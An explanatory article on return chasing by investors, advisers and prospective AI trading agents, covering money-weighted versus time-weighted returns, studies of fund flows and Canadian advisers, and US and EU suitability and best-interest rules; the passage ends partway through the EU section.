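# How to stop AI financial agents from chasing returns with clients' money

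## What is return chasing, and when is it a mistake?

Return chasing is buying assets or funds because they rose recently, or selling them because they fell, without a tested reason to expect the trend to last. Individual investors and some of the professionals who advise them do it. Much of it comes from extrapolation, which means giving recent outcomes more weight in a forecast than the data justify. For example, an investor is chasing returns if they move retirement savings into a technology fund because it gained 40% last year and they assume this year will be similar.

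Much of this happens through funds. A fund pools money from many investors, who each own a share of it, and buys a portfolio of stocks, bonds or other assets. Investors in a mutual fund (or open-end fund) buy and redeem shares once a day at the value of the holdings, while shares of an exchange-traded fund, or ETF, trade on a stock exchange all day. Both charge an annual fee, a percentage of assets that comes out of the fund whether it did well or badly. An active fund has a manager who picks investments to try to beat the market. An index fund holds the securities in a published index, such as the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and usually charges less. Active managers find index funds hard to beat. In *European Active/Passive Barometer*, Gorbatikov and Garcia-Zarate (2026) report that active managers had a success rate of 11.9% against comparable passive (index) funds across 39 equity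 categories over the ten years to June 2026.

A financial adviser recommends investments or manages a portfolio for a client, often for a fee that grows with the portfolio. A broker carries out orders to buy and sell, and may also recommend trades. In both cases, the money belongs to the client, who bears any losses.

In 2026 retail brokerages began letting AI agents trade in customers' accounts. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, forecasts or instructions to other software. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out steps, such as placing orders, without a person approving each one. A language model on its own can recommend a fund, but an agent with access to a brokerage account can also look up past returns, choose a fund and buy it.

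### Trades that resemble return chasing

Many trades follow past returns, or appear to, without being return chasing. Momentum is the measured tendency of stocks that did well over roughly the past year to keep doing well for some months. To exploit it, a momentum strategy ranks stocks by past return, buys the top group, holds it for a set period, then ranks again. An investor who follows this rule has a reason for the trade, has tested it on data, and knows in advance when to sell. Someone who buys last year's best fund may end up owning many of the same stocks but has none of these things.

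Rebalancing is the opposite of return chasing. An investor who rebalances trades back to the portfolio's target weights by selling some of what rose and buying some of what fell. This corrects drift, the change in a portfolio's weights that comes from price movements alone. For example, when stocks rise faster than bonds, a portfolio that began with 60% in stocks ends up with more than that. Drift can leave a person with a return chaser's portfolio without a single trade. In *Some Fund Investors Have Veered Off Course. It Could Cost Them*, an article for the research firm Morningstar, Ptak (2026) reported that fund investors' asset allocations were the most uneven since 2008.

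Clients also trade because their lives change. A person who retires after a bad year for stocks and moves half the portfolio into bonds is selling an asset that fell, but they are doing so because their salary has ended and they are about to start making withdrawals. That reason would have been just as good after a year of gains.

### A worked example

Suppose a fund gains 40% in one year and loses 20% in the next. A dollar that stays in for both years grows to $1.12 (1.40 × 0.80), a return of about 5.8% a year. This 5.8% is the fund's time-weighted return, which measures the performance of the fund itself, regardless of money flowing in or out. Most returns that funds report are time-weighted.

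Now take an investor who puts in $1,000 at the start, sees the 40% gain, and adds $9,000. The account holds $10,400 at the beginning of the second year and $8,320 at the end of it, so $1,680 of the $10,000 paid in is gone. The money-weighted return is the return investors earn on the money they had in the fund, given when they put it in and took it out. It is the yearly rate r that reconciles the payments with the final balance:

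1,000 × (1 + r)² + 9,000 × (1 + r) = 8,320

The solution is about −15.5% a year. The fund made money over the two years and its investor lost money, because most of the investor's dollars were there only for the bad year. Two other people who put the same $10,000 into the same fund help to interpret that number:

| Investor | Paid in at the start | Paid in after year one | Final balance | Money-weighted return |
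|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invests everything at once | $10,000 | $0 | $11,200 | 5.8% |
| Saves the same amount each year | $5,000 | $5,000 | $9,600 | −2.7% |
| Adds after the good year | $1,000 | $9,000 | $8,320 | −15.5% |

The steady saver never looked at past returns but still earned 8.5 percentage points a year less than the fund. If the loss had come before the gain, the same saver would have earned about 16.4% a year, while the fund's time-weighted return would still have been 5.8%. So a shortfall against the fund is weak evidence of return chasing unless we also know why the investor added money when they did.

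### What chasing costs

Morningstar publishes the best-known estimate of this shortfall every year. The latest edition, *Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026), estimated that the average dollar in US mutual funds and ETFs earned 8.7% a year over the ten years to the end of 2025, while the funds themselves returned 9.9%. The difference of 1.2 percentage points a year is about 12% of the funds' return. Ptak estimates that timing cost investors around $3.8 trillion over the decade.

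The calculation treats nearly 23,000 funds as one account. It adds up their assets and monthly flows, then solves the equation above, over 120 months instead of two years, for the constant monthly rate that turns the opening balance into the closing one after counting every flow. For comparison, it compounds the opening assets at the funds' own returns, as though nobody had added or withdrawn money. The sample includes funds that closed or merged during the decade but excludes funds launched after 2015. The result describes the average dollar, not the average investor, because the data don't record when each investor bought or sold.

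The gap between what funds return and what the average dollar invested in them earns varies by type of fund. In US stock funds, the average dollar earned 12.8% a year while the funds returned 13.3%. In funds that specialize in one sector, it earned 9.4% while the funds returned 10.6%. ETFs, which are easier to trade, had a wider gap than open-end funds (1.6 percentage points against 1.2). Fees made little difference to the gap, but it was much larger in the most volatile fifth of funds (2.1 points) than in the least volatile fifth (0.4 points).

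The first US bitcoin ETFs, which listed in January 2024, are a clear example of return chasing. Through June 2026 these funds returned 8.5% a year, but the average dollar in them lost about 5.8% a year. Investors added the most money in early 2024 and the first half of 2025, after bitcoin had already climbed, and then withdrew money as the price fell.

Ptak warns against treating the 1.2-point gap as a measure of return chasing, because investing part of every paycheck or rebalancing regularly can also create a gap. The study's flow data suggest that this caveat matters. Over the decade, investors took about $1.55 trillion out of the US stock funds in the sample, the group with the highest returns, and put about $1.45 trillion into taxable bond funds, which returned 3.0% a year. Little of this looks like return chasing. Some of it was probably rebalancing, some was older savers reducing risk,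 and some may have been money moving to newer stock funds outside the sample. Weighted by starting assets, the gaps within categories average only about 0.8 points, so the rest of the 1.2 points presumably comes from money moving between categories.

Return chasing lowers the money-weighted return even when it costs the investor nothing, as Hayley (2018) shows in *Further Biases in Using Dollar-Weighted Returns to Infer Investment Timing Effects*. If the fund in the $9,000 example earns 5% in the second year, the same as any alternative the investor could have chosen, the late money loses nothing by going into this fund. Yet the fund's time-weighted return is 21.2% a year and the investor's money-weighted return is 8.3%, a gap of almost 13 percentage points.

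This happens because a money-weighted return is a weighted average of the returns in each period, and the weights must sum to one. Adding money after a good year raises the weight on later years, and so lowers the weight on the good year after it is over. Hayley calls this the hindsight effect. If returns are random and flows respond to the latest return, the expected gap over a long period is approximately

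−½ × w × σ²

where σ² is the variance of the fund's returns and w is the new money that arrives, as a share of the fund, per unit of above-average return. Suppose a fund's annual returns have a standard deviation of 20%, and a return ten points above average brings in new money worth 6% of the fund (so w is 0.6). The formula then gives a gap of 1.2 points a year, with no change in anyone's expected wealth. It also implies wider gaps in more volatile funds. Ptak suspects that volatile funds provoke people into badly timed trades, which may be true, but the same pattern would appear if their timing were merely neutral.

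To separate real timing from hindsight, Hayley starts with an imaginary history in which every period earns the same assumed average return and no money moves. Hayley then adds the actual data in date order: the first return, the first flow, the second return, and so on. Any change in the result when a return is added comes from money already in place, so it is genuine good or bad timing, while any change when a flow is added is hindsight. The assumed average matters because using the sample's own average guarantees that above-average stretches precede below-average ones, which creates some apparent bad timing. Hayley calculates that this error turns about a third of the gap into apparent bad timing. An earlier study by Vicente and Muñoz had attributed 0.71 points of a 1.80-point gap in US stock funds to bad timing, and a third of that gap is 0.60 points.

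Morningstar's *The More Investors Traded, the Less Their Average Dollar Made* gives returns of 7.0% for the average dollar and 8.2% for the funds in the sample used for the previous edition of its study. Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026) reexamined that sample in *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns* and found that poor timing cost investors only 0.10% a year. In *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?*, Riley (2026), one of the four authors, limits this finding to investors in aggregate and accepts that particular people and funds can still suffer real timing losses. The bitcoin ETFs look like such a case. Hindsight may inflate the 14-point gap, but it can't account for the average dollar losing money in funds that rose.

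Frazzini and Lamont (2008), in *Dumb money*, avoided the hindsight problem by looking only at returns after the money had moved. Using US stock funds from 1980 to 2003, they compared the returns of the mix of funds investors chose with the returns of the mix they would have held if every fund had received new money in proportion to its size. Choosing among funds cost investors 0.07% to 0.09% a month, or roughly 0.8% to 1% a year, about as much as a typical fund charged in expenses.

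The paper's example is Janus, a fund company with heavy holdings of technology stocks. In 1999 investors sent $37 billion to Janus funds and $16 billion to Fidelity, which had three times the assets. Technology stocks collapsed soon afterwards, and by 2001 investors were taking about $12 billion out of Janus. Across the whole sample, stocks popular with high-inflow funds trailed those held by low-inflow funds by about 9% over the following three years. Much of this gap arises because money that follows past returns tends to go into growth stocks, which are expensive relative to the company's accounting value and have had low average returns. Adjusting for this and similar traits reduces the gap to about 3%.

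The two cost estimates, near 1% a year and 0.10% a year, are far apart, but they come from studies that measured different things in different periods. Frazzini and Lamont looked only at choices among stock funds, and the effect they found was largest from 1999 to 2003, around the technology crash. Fulkerson and colleagues covered 2015 through 2024, which had no reversal on that scale. Return chasing probably costs little on average in most decades and a great deal in a few episodes, and an investor in the middle of such an episode can't reliably recognize it.

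### The belief behind the trades

Fund flows alone do not show what people were thinking when they moved their money. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) compared six surveys from between 1963 and 2011 that asked individual investors, corporate finance chiefs, newsletter writers and others where they thought the stock market was going. They regressed these expectations on the market's return over the previous twelve months. The coefficient, called the loading on past returns, measures how much a forecast changes with past returns. In the Gallup survey, a 20% rise in the market over the past year was associated with an expected return about 1.8 percentage points higher.

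Respondents gave the most weight to the most recent returns. On average across the surveys, the return from four quarters earlier counted about a tenth as much as the latest quarter's. Greenwood and Shleifer converted the Gallup answers into percentages. The expected return for the coming year peaked at 14.3% in January 2000, shortly before the technology crash, and reached its low of 3.9% in February 2009, just before US stocks began a long recovery.

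Investors also acted on the expectations they reported in surveys. Flows into stock funds moved closely with the Gallup measure (a correlation of 0.69). If the expectations had been accurate, they would have predicted later returns one for one. Instead, high expectations preceded low returns on average. This result is less secure than the others, because the twelve-month relation is statistically significant for the newsletters, which have almost fifty years of monthly data, but not for Gallup, which has a much shorter record. It is well established that investors extrapolate, but less well established that one could profit by betting against them.

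### When following past returns is reasonable

Past returns can still be useful information. In *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers* (1993), Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman ranked US stocks by their returns over the preceding three to twelve months, bought the best performers, and sold the worst ones short (sold borrowed shares to profit from a fall). Between 1965 and 1989, the version that ranked stocks on six months of returns and held them for six months earned about 12% a year. This is the best evidence for following returns, but it applies to a specific procedure of trading many individual stocks, holding them for months, and selling them by a fixed rule.

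Following the past returns of funds can also be rational, at least in theory. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), modeled investors who do not know which managers have skill and who learn about it from results. A good year raises their estimate of the manager, so they send money. But skill does not scale, because a larger fund moves prices against itself when it trades and has to go further down its list of ideas. Money keeps arriving until

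expected skill − cost of size − fee = 0

where expected skill is the extra return over the market that investors would expect if the fund were tiny. Say investors expect 3 points of skill, the fee is 1 point, and each billion dollars of assets costs 1 point of return. The fund will grow to $2 billion. If a good year raises the estimate of skill to 4 points, another billion comes in, and the expected advantage over the market is zero again.

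In this model, investors move money into last year's winners, the winners then do no better than the market, and nobody has made a mistake. So the fact that flows follow returns does not prove that investors are foolish. But the model also gives investors who arrive late no reason to join in. Once the money has arrived, a new buyer can expect at most to match an index fund of the same risk, and Frazzini and Lamont's results suggest that buyers have often done worse.

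Research on whether fund performance persists gives little support to picking funds by last year's ranking. Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, found that common factors in stock returns, together with expenses, almost completely explained why some stock funds seemed to keep winning. The apparent skill of their managers came mostly from the momentum of the stocks they held, and funds that followed a momentum strategy did not earn more. The factors failed to explain persistence only among the very worst funds. Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, reproduced Carhart's results for 1963 to 1993 but found no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018. Someone who buys last year's winners is therefore relying on a pattern that had faded by the mid-1990s. Choi and Zhao's result also weakens the case for dropping last year's worst fund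 on its return alone, and a high fee is a better reason because it recurs every year.

The relation between past and future returns also depends on the horizon. Over weeks, stocks tend to reverse. Bruce Lehmann, in *Fads, Martingales, and Market Efficiency* (1990), found that US stocks that had risen in one week tended to fall back in the next. Over several months to a year, momentum dominates. Over a few years, returns reverse again, as in the three-year shortfall of the stocks that high-inflow funds held. Frazzini and Lamont observed that ordinary fund buyers' purchases did well for about three months, but the buyers kept the funds into the period when that advantage reversed.

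### A working test

These findings suggest a test for a trade, whether a person or an AI agent makes it. The trade is harmful return chasing if past returns drive it, no stated and tested reason supports it, and it falls outside the client's mandate. The mandate is the written statement of the client's goals, target weights and limits.

Past returns drive a trade if the buyer would not have made it had the fund been flat last year, with the same holdings, fee and place in the portfolio. The monthly saver would still have bought the fund, but the investor with the $9,000 almost certainly would not have. A tested reason has to exist before the trade, include how long the trend should last, and rest on data other than the rise that first attracted attention. "Technology has strong momentum" does not qualify. A rule that buys the top tenth of stocks each month and sells them six months later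 might qualify if someone has tested its returns after costs. A client whose mandate sets aside 5% for such a strategy is not chasing returns, even in a year when the strategy loses money.

The $9,000 purchase would still have been a mistake if the fund in the example had gained another 40%, because the test doesn't consider outcomes. The test depends on how specific the mandate is. An adviser who moves a client from 50% to 70% in stocks after a rally is plainly chasing returns, but if the mandate allows anything between 30% and 90%, the test will not detect it because the trade stays within the plan.

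## Do human advisers chase returns, and why?

Many human advisers chase returns, both with clients' money and with their own. The evidence is strong, at least for people who sell mutual funds in Canada. The reason is harder to establish, but it matters because a rule that removes one cause may do nothing about another.

Advisers may chase returns because of how they are paid. Many charge clients nothing directly and earn commissions on the funds they sell, so they can earn more from a client who keeps moving into last year's winners than from one who stays put. Advisers may also sincerely expect past returns to continue, as ordinary investors do. Or they may be catering to clients who believe that winners keep winning. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) models this catering. Investors in the model hire managers they trust, because trust makes taking risks less frightening.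 If those investors have biased expectations, the managers pander to the bias.

These explanations lead to different predictions about things that researchers can observe:

| Situation | If the cause is pay | If the cause is sincere belief | If the cause is catering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser invests their own money | They avoid the poor funds they sell | They buy what they recommend | Their portfolio need not resemble their clients' |
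| The adviser leaves the industry | Any chasing done for show stops | They keep chasing | Any chasing done for show stops |
| A client arrives with cheap index funds | The adviser suggests funds that pay more | The adviser suggests funds they expect to win | The adviser leaves the portfolio alone |
| A client has to change advisers | The client's trades change if the new adviser's pay differs | The client picks up the new adviser's habits | The client keeps their old habits |

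An adviser can have more than one motive. Someone who sincerely believes in a fund may also be happy to take the commission on it.

### What Canadian advisers buy for themselves

The best data come from two large Canadian firms that sell mutual funds. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses the firms' trading records from 1999 to 2013, which include most advisers' personal accounts. An earlier draft (2018) reports 4,407 advisers, of whom 3,276 had a personal portfolio at their firm. Those 3,276 advisers had 488,263 clients. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser chose to show it.

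These advisers recommended funds and placed the orders, but could not trade at their own discretion. They could sell any company's mutual funds but no individual stocks. Their clients were mostly small savers, with a median account of about C$23,500.

To measure return chasing, Linnainmaa and colleagues ranked all mutual funds by their after-fee return over the previous year, then took the average percentile rank of the funds each person bought. Someone who picked funds at random would average about 50. Clients averaged 60 and advisers 63. A buyer who picked three-quarters of their funds at random and the rest from the top fifth would also average 60.

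This measure is fairly crude. It can't distinguish chasing returns from following a tested momentum rule. Also, because funds grow when they do well, a person who bought funds in proportion to their size would probably score a little above 50 without ever looking at past returns. But neither problem explains why some advisers and their clients score much higher than others, and most of the study's tests rely on those differences.

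Advisers paid an average expense ratio of 2.44% a year on their own funds, about the same as the 2.35% clients paid. Both groups had "net returns" of about −3% a year, but this figure is a net alpha, which is the return after fees minus what a passive portfolio with similar risks would have earned. A client who made 5% in a year when that portfolio made 8% would have an alpha of −3%, even though the account grew.

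Most of the 3% is fees. Before fees, neither group's alpha was statistically different from zero, and fund expenses alone took about 2.4% a year. Chasing returns may also have contributed, but the study doesn't isolate its cost.

If anything, advisers invested their own money worse than their clients'. Commissions on their personal purchases brought their returns up to roughly their clients' level. In the 2018 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues estimate that advisers lost 3.0% a year against the benchmark even after counting these commissions, and would have lost only 2.3% if they had copied their clients' portfolios exactly. The funds that advisers bought only for themselves ranked about 5 percentile points higher on past returns than the funds that only clients bought, and they also charged more. Pay alone can't easily explain this, because advisers who knew that the funds they sold were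 bad would have no reason to buy worse ones for themselves.

The pay explanation could still hold if advisers buy poor funds for themselves so that they can tell clients they own them too. Linnainmaa and colleagues tested this by following more than 400 advisers who stopped advising, nearly 90% of whom kept a portfolio at their old firm. With no clients left to persuade, they still bought funds that averaged the 58th percentile of past-year returns, slightly lower than before. They traded more than they had as advisers (annual turnover rose from 35% to 53%), and their funds were still as expensive compared with others of the same type.

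Linnainmaa and colleagues also found that advisers' return chasing was more closely correlated with their clients' when the advisers had larger portfolios of their own. The correlation was 0.11 among advisers whose portfolios were smallest relative to their clients' assets, and 0.36 among those whose portfolios were largest. If advisers chased returns in their own accounts just for show, those with larger portfolios should do it less, because it would cost them more.

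Some advisers appear in the records as clients before they began advising. Their purchases then averaged the 67th percentile of past returns, compared with the 64th after they became advisers. They seem to have already chased returns by then, rather than picking up the habit through years of selling, though some may have learned it from their own advisers.

### Who influences whom

Advisers and clients would also look alike if return-chasing clients sought out return-chasing advisers. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2016), in a still earlier draft that used three firms, examined this possibility most closely for return chasing. They first tried to predict how much each client chased returns from age, income, risk tolerance, financial knowledge and similar traits. These traits explained 1.0% of the variation, and clients who reported more financial knowledge chased more. Adding the adviser's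 identity raised the figure to 17.6%.

They then looked at clients whose adviser had died, retired or quit. These clients seldom chose the replacement themselves, because firms usually hand an adviser's whole client list to one successor. In the 2018 draft, 85% of these clients stayed with their firm, and 87% of those who stayed got the same new adviser as the rest of their group.

On average, a displaced client's return chasing moved 30% of the way from the level of the old adviser's other clients to the level of the new adviser's clients. For example, if the new adviser's clients bought funds that ranked 10 percentile points higher, the newcomer's purchases ranked about 3 points higher. The true influence may be larger, because chance variation in a few purchases per client tends to bias such estimates toward zero. Clients also bring their own habits. Among these clients, the client's identity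 alone explained 7.5% of the variation in chasing, the adviser's alone explained 19.8%, and the two together explained 27.1%.

The timing of purchases is even stronger evidence. When an adviser bought a fund for the first time, there was a 45% chance that at least one of their clients also bought it for the first time that month. The chance was never above 4% for the clients of a randomly chosen other adviser. Catering to clients might explain why an adviser goes along with a client's idea, but not why the adviser would put their own savings into the same fund that month.

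Advisers influence how much of a client's portfolio is in stocks, as well as the choice of fund. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, used records of more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients at four Canadian firms. Client traits such as risk tolerance, age and investment horizon explained only 12% of the variation in the share held in stocks. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 30%. In a draft of the same paper, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) report that the adviser's own allocation to stocks was by far the strongest predictor of the client's, even after controlling for the characteristics of both.

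Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the share in stocks by 20 percentage points. That is half the difference between the least risk-tolerant clients, who held 40% in stocks, and the most risk-tolerant, who held 80%. So two similar clients could end up with quite different portfolios because they had different advisers. The two firms in the later study are among these four, so this finding doesn't independently confirm the return-chasing results.

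Advisers' beliefs are also reflected in their clients' returns. Linnainmaa and colleagues sorted advisers by the performance of their own portfolios and found that clients of the top tenth earned about 1.6 percentage points a year more than clients of the bottom tenth. Advisers who held expensive, poorly diversified funds had, if anything, more clients than their peers, which may be why competition hasn't eliminated the mistake.

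### Where pay does matter

The same records contain good evidence of self-interest. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015) examined funds with a deferred sales charge, which held 64% of client assets. When a client buys such a fund, the fund company typically pays the adviser 5% at once and then 0.5% a year. A client who sells early pays a charge, which typically starts at 5% and falls to zero after seven years. Once the charge has expired, the adviser can earn more by moving the client to another fund.

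Advisers responded to that incentive. Clients sold between 1% and 2% of these holdings in a normal month, but sales jumped at exactly 84 months. Of the clients who sold then, 89% bought another fund, compared with 71% in other months, so most of them didn't need the cash. And 88% of the replacements were funds of the same type, compared with 38% at other times, so most of these clients weren't rebalancing or changing strategy either. Advisers often chose a replacement that paid them 1% a year instead of 0.5%. Clients ended up with nearly the same investment and may have owed tax on the sale.

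These trades are churning rather than return chasing, but commissions could encourage chasing too. Advisers whose clients chased returns more also had clients who traded more. Linnainmaa and colleagues tested how well an adviser's pay and own return chasing predicted how much the adviser's clients chased returns. Total pay per dollar of client assets explained 0.4% of the variation, and adding the adviser's own return chasing raised this to 11.2%.

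Commissions were the normal form of pay in this sample, so the comparison is mostly between advisers who earned more from them and those who earned less. For that reason, I don't think the result shows that pay hardly matters.

This evidence doesn't show how much chasing would remain if nobody earned a commission. Pay may also affect who becomes an adviser. People who think a good picker can beat the market are more likely to choose the job, and a firm that profits from expensive funds could hire sincere believers and let them advise clients as they see fit. Linnainmaa and colleagues doubt that the firms they studied did this, because the advisers ran their own practices under the firm's brand and the firms checked little beyond their licenses.

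### Advisers' reactions to a return-chasing client

Trading records leave out the conversation between adviser and client. To observe it, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, trained people to pose as clients and sent them to advisers. Some presented portfolios that reflected return chasing, some company stock, and some index funds with very low fees.

Advisers encouraged the return chasing. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the visitor had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. Pure catering can't explain this, since an adviser who only wanted to please would have praised the visitor's index funds. A weaker form of catering is still possible, because advisers can easily agree with clients who already want what the adviser sells.

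Mullainathan and colleagues emphasize that advisers reinforced the biases that were in their own financial interest. That fits the pay explanation, but an adviser who sincerely believed in active funds would have given the same advice. The experiment varied the client's portfolio but not the adviser's pay, so it can't show whether pay or belief explains the advice. The Canadian advisers' own investment accounts are better evidence, and they support the belief explanation.

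### Professionals who serve institutions

The Canadian evidence covers advisers at two firms that accounted for roughly 5% of their sector, and the records end in 2013. Index funds then had only 1.5% of the Canadian fund market, compared with 9% in the United States, and these advisers put almost none of their own or their clients' money into them. An adviser who charges a flat fee and recommends index funds might behave quite differently.

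Institutional investors chase returns too. Pension plans, endowments and foundations usually hire outside firms to invest their money, often with a consultant's help. Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, examined how 3,400 of these institutions made such decisions between 1994 and 2003. The institutions hired managers after large positive excess returns, which did not continue. According to LeCompte's summary of a 2006 draft, managers of domestic stocks had excess returns of 12.0% before hiring and 0.7% after.

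Goyal and Wahal also compared fired managers with their replacements. The institutions' excess returns would have been no different if they had kept the managers they fired, so switching gained them nothing even before counting the cost of moving a large portfolio to another firm.

Newer data show a similar pattern. Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2024), in *Choosing Investment Managers*, studied 5,245 hiring decisions by 1,336 US institutions from 2002 to 2017. They compared each manager hired with the others who offered the same kind of investment that year. A typical candidate had about a 1% chance of being hired. In relative terms, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past performance raised that chance by about 29%, and having a personal connection to the institution raised it by about 18%.

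Over the next three years, the managers who got the job earned 0.93 percentage points less in total than the ones who didn't. The gap came from public pension systems, whose choices lagged by 1.17 points, while the difference for other institutions was indistinguishable from zero. Because the institutions selected on connections as well as past returns, the gap doesn't show how much chasing returns alone cost them.

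Expert help doesn't seem to solve the problem. According to the investment writer Larry Swedroe, *Picking Winners?* by Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez found no evidence that consultants' recommendations of fund managers add value for the institutions that pay for them. This doesn't show how heavily consultants rely on past returns.

Sales commissions don't explain a pension board's decisions well. Belief explains them better, but boards may also have a motive that resembles catering. Goyal and colleagues suggest that trustees who hire a manager they have connections to may lower their legal risk or their risk of bad headlines. Hiring a manager with a strong record could offer the same protection, because if the manager then does badly, the trustees can point to the record everyone saw at the time.

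### What clients may get in return

Advisers can chase returns and still leave some clients better off, if those clients would otherwise have kept their savings in cash. To test this, Foerster and colleagues used a 2001 rule that imposed licensing and capital requirements on fund advisers everywhere in Canada except Quebec. The rule cut households' likelihood of using an adviser by roughly 10% relative to Quebec, for reasons unrelated to whether they wanted advice. In their 2014 draft, they estimated that having an adviser raised the share of risky assets in a household's portfolio by 30 percentage points. This estimate applies to households that gained or lost an adviser because of the rule, and others may respond differently.

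If stocks are expected to return 6% a year more than safe assets, an extra 30 percentage points in stocks adds 1.8% a year to the expected return. But clients paid about 1.7% a year more than a lifecycle fund would have cost. Such a fund holds a mix of stocks and bonds and shifts toward bonds as retirement approaches. The extra cost leaves a gain of about 0.1% a year, or 0.3% using the published version's cost figure of 1.5%. The client takes on considerably more risk for this very small gain, and could have had the same stocks for less by buying the lifecycle fund directly.

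Advisers may also help by keeping clients calm. A client who sells everything near the bottom of a crash can lose more than years of fees, so an adviser who prevents that one sale might be worth the money. Foerster and colleagues mention reduced anxiety as a possible benefit but did not test it. The 2016 draft by Linnainmaa and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Both advisers and clients were more likely to sell funds that had fallen below their purchase price than funds that had risen above it, even in retirement accounts, where selling at a loss brings no tax benefit. Selling one losing fund to buy another is different from panicking in a crash. But return chasing involves selling losers as well as buying winners, and having an adviser did not prevent that selling.

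## What do suitability and best-interest rules require?

Rules on financial advice in the United States and Europe mostly rest on two duties. Suitability is the duty to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation fits the client's circumstances. A best-interest duty is stricter, because the adviser or broker must also put the client's interest ahead of their own. Both duties deal more directly with someone who recommends a fund for the commission than with someone who believes in the fund enough to buy it for their own retirement, as many of the Canadian advisers apparently did.

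An example makes the regimes easier to compare. A cautious 60-year-old client is five years from retirement and has $400,000 saved in bonds and broad stock funds. An adviser moves all of it into last year's best technology fund, sincerely believing this is good for the client.

### Brokers in the United States

The older of the two main rules for US brokers is FINRA's *2111. Suitability*. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the brokers' self-regulatory body, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. Rule 2111 has three parts:

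- The broker must understand an investment's potential risks and rewards, and have a reasonable basis to believe that it suits at least some investors.
- The broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that it suits this customer, given their age, finances, other investments, goals, time horizon, need for ready cash, tolerance for risk and similar facts.
- A series of recommended trades must not be excessive for the customer when taken together, even if each trade would be suitable on its own.

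Since June 2020, a newer SEC rule, Regulation Best Interest, has replaced Rule 2111 for recommendations to people who invest for personal, family or household purposes, including the 60-year-old. Rule 2111 still covers institutions, but protects them less. A broker can skip the check on fit if the institution seems able to judge risks independently and confirms that it is using its own judgment. A pension plan that buys last year's winners could easily meet both conditions.

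eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the text in the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out four obligations:

- Disclosure: the broker tells the customer in writing about fees, the limits of the service and conflicts of interest, before or when making the recommendation.
- Care: the broker uses reasonable diligence, care and skill. This obligation repeats the three parts of Rule 2111, but replaces "suitable" with "in the best interest" and adds costs to what the broker must understand.
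- Conflict of interest: the firm has written policies to identify conflicts and disclose or eliminate them. It must reduce incentives that could lead individual brokers to put themselves first, and must end sales contests and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited period.
- Compliance: the firm has and enforces written policies designed to achieve all of this.

The care obligation rules out the fund in the 60-year-old's case. If the fund loses half its value, the client loses $200,000 and has five years of salary left to replace it. It is hard to see a reasonable basis for believing this risk is in a cautious person's best interest.

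A broker can breach the care obligation even if they sincerely believe a recommendation is in the client's best interest. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations, which gives the staff's non-binding views, describes the test as an objective evaluation of the recommendation and the client's profile at the time. The staff also expect brokers to compare reasonably available alternatives before deciding what to recommend. If a client wants exposure to one sector, for example, the broker should first compare the types of product that would provide it, instead of choosing one product and then looking for others like it. A broker who starts from last year's performance ranking is choosing among products before making that comparison.

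A supervisor could probably prove the case with the client's profile, which records a low tolerance for risk, and a statement showing the whole account invested in one technology fund. The broker's notes on alternatives and costs would help, but the supervisor would not need to prove what the broker believed. Regulation Best Interest does not require brokers to document their comparison of alternatives, though SEC staff warn that a firm may struggle to show compliance without a record of its reasons. They consider records particularly important when a recommendation looks inconsistent with the client's goals.

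The profile may be unreliable. A client who has just watched technology stocks climb may report a higher tolerance for risk than they did a year earlier, and the new profile will fit the trade. The staff say that brokers must not rely on materially outdated or inaccurate client information, but a recent answer on a signed form is hard to challenge.

### Investment advisers in the United States

Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty, which the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides into loyalty and care. Loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Care includes giving advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. The client and adviser can agree on a narrower service, but the client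 can't waive the duty altogether.

The technology trade would breach the adviser's duty of care for the same reason it would breach the broker's care obligation, and SEC staff consider the two standards to produce substantially similar results. But a broker's obligation applies when the broker makes a recommendation, while an adviser's duty covers the whole relationship and includes monitoring where the service is ongoing. For example, if the client retires early, an adviser who still manages the account may have to ask about the client's goals again and change the advice.

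The SEC can also act without proving bad intent, because negligence is enough under section 206(2) of the Investment Advisers Act. Advisers must investigate an investment well enough to avoid basing their advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. A one-year return is accurate but surely incomplete as a reason to move someone's life savings. This requirement probably comes closer than any other wording in the US rules to addressing return chasing directly.

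### The European Union

The EU's main law on investment advice is MiFID II, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive. A firm that gives advice or manages a portfolio must learn about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses) and objectives (including tolerance for risk). It may recommend only what is suitable. Before the trade, the firm gives the client a written report explaining how the advice meets their objectives. The firm must also consider whether a cheaper or simpler equivalent product would serve the client as well.

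The 60-year-old's risk tolerance is again enough to make the trade unsuitable. A supervisor would compare the firm's record of that tolerance with the suitability report.

Another MiFID II rule applies because the client's money was already invested. When a firm advises switching investments, it must analyze the costs and benefits and be able to show that the benefits are greater. This could stop a lot of return chasing, but the firm estimates the benefits itself. Suppose switching costs the client $4,000. An adviser who extrapolates from the technology fund's past returns, and so expects it to beat the old portfolio by five percentage points, can justify the switch by claiming a benefit of $20,000 in the first year alone.

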